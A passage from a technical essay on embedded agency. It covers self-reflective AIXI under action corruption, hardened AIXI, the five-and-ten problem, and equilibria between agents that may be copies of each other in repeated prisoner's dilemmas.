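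The proof seems to carry over if ρ is a proper probability distribution that dominates μ^π. Merging then follows from dominance in one step, instead of one step for each mixture. The bound on errors after a deviation holds for any two distributions over histories. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, Q_ρ(h, a) differs from the true action-value by at most the difference between ρ and μ^π after h and a. The rest of the argument involves only the real policy and environment.

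A reflective-oracle predictor meets both requirements for an exploring one-step planner in an environment that is computable with the oracle. Ordinary ξ_U does not clearly meet either, because some of its probability is missing and nobody has shown that it dominates the history of an agent that plans with it. Exploration fixes neither problem, so although it can make up for a lack of self-trust, it cannot make up for a missing grain of truth.

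## What happens when actions are altered, already predicted or shared with a copy?

The agent in sink or swim would do better without its doubts about itself, but such doubts can also be correct. Wyeth discusses an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's hardware and make it misbehave.

### A robot in a radioactive room

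Suppose the robot can either work in the corridor each day for a reward of 0.5 or enter a radioactive room. In the room, it gets a reward of 1 for cleaning and 0 for smashing the equipment. It always chooses to clean, but the radiation makes it smash the equipment 60 per cent of the time. The average reward for entering is therefore 0.4, so the robot should stay in the corridor.

A full planner never works this out. It values the room by the best action available there, which gives a reward of 1. When it smashes the equipment, it learns only that smashing gives no reward, and the next day it goes back in, planning to clean. AIXI does the same because, as Wyeth puts it, "deliberation crowds out prediction": it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

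If the robot is a one-step planner, it can learn from its own record. Suppose it assigns credence 0.9 to the hypothesis that the room is harmless and the robot cleans there with probability 0.99, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that radiation reduces this probability to 0.4. Both hypotheses make entering equally likely. The robot first expects to clean with probability 0.93, so it enters. If it then smashes the equipment, its credence in the radiation hypothesis rises to 0.87 and its predicted chance of cleaning falls to 0.48. Entering now looks worse than remaining in the corridor, so the robot doesn't enter again.

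In an earlier example by Nate Soares, a box of prizes destroys itself if too much computation heats up the agent's hardware. Wyeth finds this a less convincing criticism of AIXI because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations could learn from experience that long computations destroy the prizes. Radiation is a harder problem because it changes the actions themselves.

The online discussion *Failures of an embodied AIXI* contains a similar argument about AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. One participant argues that AIXItl would give up nothing to stop a cosmic ray from altering its code, because it assumes it will keep acting as AIXI. Another objects that its predictor could learn that a machine in its environment behaves just as it does, and could predict what would happen if that machine were damaged. The reply is that AIXI would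 still plan as if it could act independently of the machine. The two points are compatible, since an agent can predict the damage correctly and still make plans that use actions the damage would prevent.

### When the agent learns correctly

To describe such cases, Wyeth uses an *action corruption* function f. Let f(a′|h, a) be the probability that the agent carries out a′ after history h if its policy selects a. The policy that an observer sees is then

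(f∘π)(a′|h) = Σ_a f(a′|h, a) π(a|h).

In the radioactive room, for example, f turns cleaning into smashing with probability 0.6. The history records what the agent did, so the self-model learns to predict f∘π rather than π.

Wyeth gives two conditions under which self-reflective AIXI learns the right action-values. The environment, the policy and f must all be computable with the reflective oracle, so that the process generating the history is among the agent's hypotheses. In addition, f must always give every action at least some fixed probability δ > 0. Then, as time goes on,

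Q_ρ(h, a) → Q^{f∘π}_μ(h, a),

so the agent's estimates come to reflect the corruption that its later actions will suffer. Wyeth calls his examples "contrived".

The minimum probability serves the same purpose as Kim and Lee's random exploration, except that it comes from the corruption. Without this minimum, a robot that smashed the equipment in a room through a one-in-a-hundred accident would stay out of the room and never learn that it is harmless.

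Accurate action-values do not guarantee that the agent selects the right action now. Q_ρ(h, a) is the value of carrying out a, whereas the agent only controls what it selects. Suppose that f replaces the selected action with each of the other actions with probability δ. With |A| actions, selecting a is then worth

(1 − |A|δ) Q(h, a) + δ Σ_b Q(h, b).

If δ is below 1/|A|, the best action to carry out is also the best one to select. Wyeth sets this limit for what he calls "noisy" situations. He allows one other kind of situation, in which the agent's selection doesn't affect what it does, so every selection is equally good.

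The rule fails if δ is too large. Suppose a green button gives a reward of 1 and a red button gives 0, but someone has crossed the wires, so δ = 1. The one-step planner correctly values pressing green above pressing red, so it keeps selecting green, pressing red and getting no reward. Wyeth thinks this is a fairly reasonable answer, because a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to take if it has control.

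### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter also devised an agent, which Wyeth now calls *hardened AIXI*, that can cope with crossed wires. At every step, it recalculates which actions it would have selected in the past and plans as if those were the actions in its history. It starts with the first action it would have selected, uses that action and the first percept to recalculate the second, and so on. This requires a fixed way to break ties, so that the percepts determine the selections.

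With the crossed wires, hardened AIXI works out that it selected green and observes a reward of 0. It can therefore learn that selecting green gives a reward of 0 and selecting red gives 1. In the radioactive room, it learns that selecting "clean" gives a reward of 1 only 40 per cent of the time. The corruption becomes part of the environment, as a rule connecting selections to percepts. If the real environment and f are both computable, the combined environment is too, so it is one of AIXI's ordinary hypotheses.

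| | Full planner | One-step planner | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive room | Keeps entering | Learns to stay out | Learns to stay out |
| Crossed wires | Keeps pressing red | Keeps pressing red | Learns to select red |
| Sink or swim, with an unfounded doubt | Jumps | May stay ashore | Jumps |

The last row shows the drawback of the one-step planner's caution. The choice between the corridor and the room has the same payoffs as the choice between the island and the water. A one-step planner that predicts good behaviour with probability 0.4 avoids both the room and the water. This caution is right for the robot, whose actions do go wrong, but wrong for the swimmer, who would have swum. If we made the agent certain that it would carry out its plans, it would cross the water but also keep returning to the room. Wyeth sees "some inherent tradeoffs" here.

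Hardened AIXI avoids the trade-off in these examples because it is uncertain only about the effects of its selections, not about the selections themselves. But it has to reconstruct its earlier selections correctly, and this model doesn't cover radiation that alters the reconstruction or the stored percepts used in it. Like AIXI, it also treats its selections as inputs, so it doesn't get the direct evidence about the world that a joint predictor gets from the agent's own actions.

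### An agent that knows what it will do next

An agent may also become nearly certain of its next action, for example by reading its own source code and working out that it will pull Left. To compare the levers, it still needs ρ(e|h, Right), its prediction of what would follow if it pulled Right. If it assigned pulling Right a probability of exactly zero, this conditional probability would be zero divided by zero.

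Ordinary learning leads to the same situation more slowly. If the agent's policy is deterministic and the predictor has a grain of truth, the self-model's probability for the action taken tends to 1, so its probability for every other action tends to 0.

A universal mixture never assigns an action probability zero, because for every finite history, some program with positive weight prints it. If we change the hypothesis that currently predicts best so that the agent pulls Right at step t, the new program must specify t, which takes about 2·log₂(t) extra bits. While the original hypothesis has most of the weight, a pull of Right at step t therefore has probability at least about 1/t², up to a constant factor. At step 1,000 this is about one in a million. Source code that determines the agent's next action can't push the probability much lower, because a slightly longer program can always add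 an exception.

The agent's estimate is therefore always defined, but it may be inaccurate. Kim and Lee's proof bounds the error after an action of true probability p by 2D/p, where D is the predictor's largest error about future events. If D is 10⁻⁶ and p is 0.05, the error is at most 0.00004. If p is also 10⁻⁶, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Convergence along the actual history makes D shrink, but p may shrink as fast or faster.

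As in sink or swim, the agent may also treat an improbable action as a sign that something has gone wrong. If the robot's code makes it stay in the corridor, it may evaluate deliberately entering the room as though its hardware were already damaged.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe a version of this difficulty for agents that reason by logical proof. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

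The agent may well find a proof of S. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the claim about taking the $10 is true, however absurd. The agent's formal system can therefore prove that if S is provable, then S is true, because the agent would find the proof and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove S. If the agent reaches this proof before one that favours the $10, it takes the $5.

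A joint predictor does not make this mistake, because a low probability of taking the $10 does not make every claim about its consequences true. It can still end up taking the $5 for a related reason. Suppose nearly all of its credence goes to a hypothesis in which both bills are genuine and it takes the $5. It gives weight δ₁ to a hypothesis in which it takes the $10 by mistake and gets $10, and weight δ₂ to one in which it takes the $10 and the bill is a forgery. The predicted value of taking the $10 is then

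$10 × δ₁ / (δ₁ + δ₂).

If δ₂ is larger than δ₁, this is less than $5. The agent then takes the $5, as it expected to, and never finds out that the other bill was good. This happens even if both weights are below a billionth. Sink or swim has the same structure, but planning more steps helps in that example because the agent's mistaken belief is about its own later actions. It doesn't help here, because the mistake is about the bill and a full planner makes it too.

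A simplicity prior may favour the genuine bill, since the other hypothesis involves both a forgery and a mistake, but this again depends on the universal machine. Wyeth notes that the predictor based on a reflective oracle never divides by zero. Wyeth leaves open what happens as action probabilities approach zero, a problem that still needs to be stated precisely. A fixed minimum probability for every action would avoid this problem.

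Meulemans and colleagues use a limit to define the predictions that follow an action of probability exactly zero. They choose a series of distributions that give every history positive probability and that converge to the agent's actual beliefs. Each distribution predicts what follows the action, and they call the limit of these predictions a *conditional completion*. The completion has to be specified separately, because the agent's beliefs about what will happen do not determine it. For example, two series can both converge to certainty that the agent takes the $5 but disagree completely about what would happen if it took the $10 bill.

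### Equilibria between similar agents

These beliefs about actions that never happen matter when an agent plays against a copy of itself. If the two always cooperate, each has to evaluate a defection that neither ever makes.

Meulemans and colleagues first study repeated games in which every player sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs. The classical solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its policy while the others' policies stay fixed.

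In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player i has its own joint predictor ρ_i, and two conditions hold:

- Its policy is an embedded best response to ρ_i, the full-planning rule defined earlier.
- Its predictions of the game agree with the distribution that all the players' policies really produce.

In the approximate version, the predictions may differ from the true distribution by up to ε, but the policy must still be an exact best response. The predictions have to be accurate only about what happens in play. A player may believe that if it defected, its opponent would defect too, and nothing contradicts this belief as long as neither defects.

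The convergence theorem assumes that all players plan fully and that each predictor has both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Then for any ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the rest of the game is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. The players meet the equilibrium's first condition from the start because of how they choose their actions, and the second follows from the merging of opinions.

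In one example, two copies can come to cooperate without knowing that they are copies. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player cares only about the current round, so fear of later retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. Each gives credence α to the other having an identical policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same prior.

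With these payoffs, a player cooperates when its credence that the other is a copy is above one half. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy defects for the first k rounds against an opponent that does the same. After k rounds of mutual defection, the credence in a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) m_k).

Suppose α is 0.1 and m_k halves in each of the first four rounds. The credence is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four. The players therefore defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. The matching defections convince them, since two unrelated policies would be less likely to keep making the same choices.

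If α, the prior credence that the other player is a copy, is too small, the players never cooperate. Suppose α = 0.01 and 2 per cent of the prior goes to policies that keep defecting against a defector. The credence in a copy then never rises above about 0.34, so both players always defect. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a larger α, since one piece of code can describe both copies.

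An *embedded equilibrium* replaces the players' private beliefs about deviations with a shared standard. This standard includes a *dependency distribution* q over the universes that the situation allows, which represents how the players' policies are related. The players use the true probabilities for actions that have positive probability in actual play and the predictions of q for all other actions. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is a best response by this standard and the situation allows the universe they produce.

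Suppose q predicts, in a single round with the same payoffs, that the players' choices match with probability 0.99, whichever action a player takes. Mutual cooperation is then an embedded equilibrium, because each player gets 2 and expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 from defecting. Mutual defection is not one, because each player gets 1 and expects 1.98 from cooperating. If q instead keeps the other player's policy fixed, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as in classical game theory.

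| | Nash | Subjective embedded | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the others do after a deviation depends on | Their actual policies | The player's own beliefs | The shared distribution q |
| Mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma | Never an equilibrium | Possible | Possible |

Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable q, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective embedded equilibrium. Neither converse holds. The convergence theorem therefore does not guarantee convergence to an embedded equilibrium, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that if all players use the same mixture, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of some approximate embedded equilibrium. If the players' beliefs are decoupled, so that a player's action is no evidence about the others' actions, a subjective embedded equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

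These results are weaker outside repeated games. If players have different private information, their histories act like correlated private signals, and the theorem leads only to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium. If they must also learn their rewards, false beliefs about untried actions can support any set of deterministic policies, as they can for a single agent.

### The causal objection

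Causal decision theorists reject cooperation in the one-round game, because defecting is better for the agent whatever the other player does. On this view, q treats a correlation as if it gave the agent control over its opponent. Someone who chooses a q in which the players' actions match has assumed the link that makes cooperation look rational.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that classical game theory also makes an assumption about deviations, which is that the other policies would stay the same. This is inaccurate if the policies are related. For example, exact copies with a deterministic policy and the same information can never get the payoff of 3 that tempts each of them to defect.

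The reply is strongest for exact copies. Even then, a causal theorist can accept that the choices will match and deny that this is a reason to cooperate. The theorems do not settle that dispute because they assume the evidential rule. If the agents are only similar, the argument also requires showing that they will match in this decision, and a record of matching choices may not be enough. In the repeated game above, if the prior gives weight 0.01 to policies that defect four times and then cooperate forever when the opponent does the same, each player's credence that the other is a copy approaches only about 0.92 as cooperation continues. The remaining 0.08 goes to independent policies that have behaved identically so far and would cooperate in the current round even if the player defected. Further cooperation cannot distinguish these policies from a copy, so the case for cooperating still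 depends partly on the prior.
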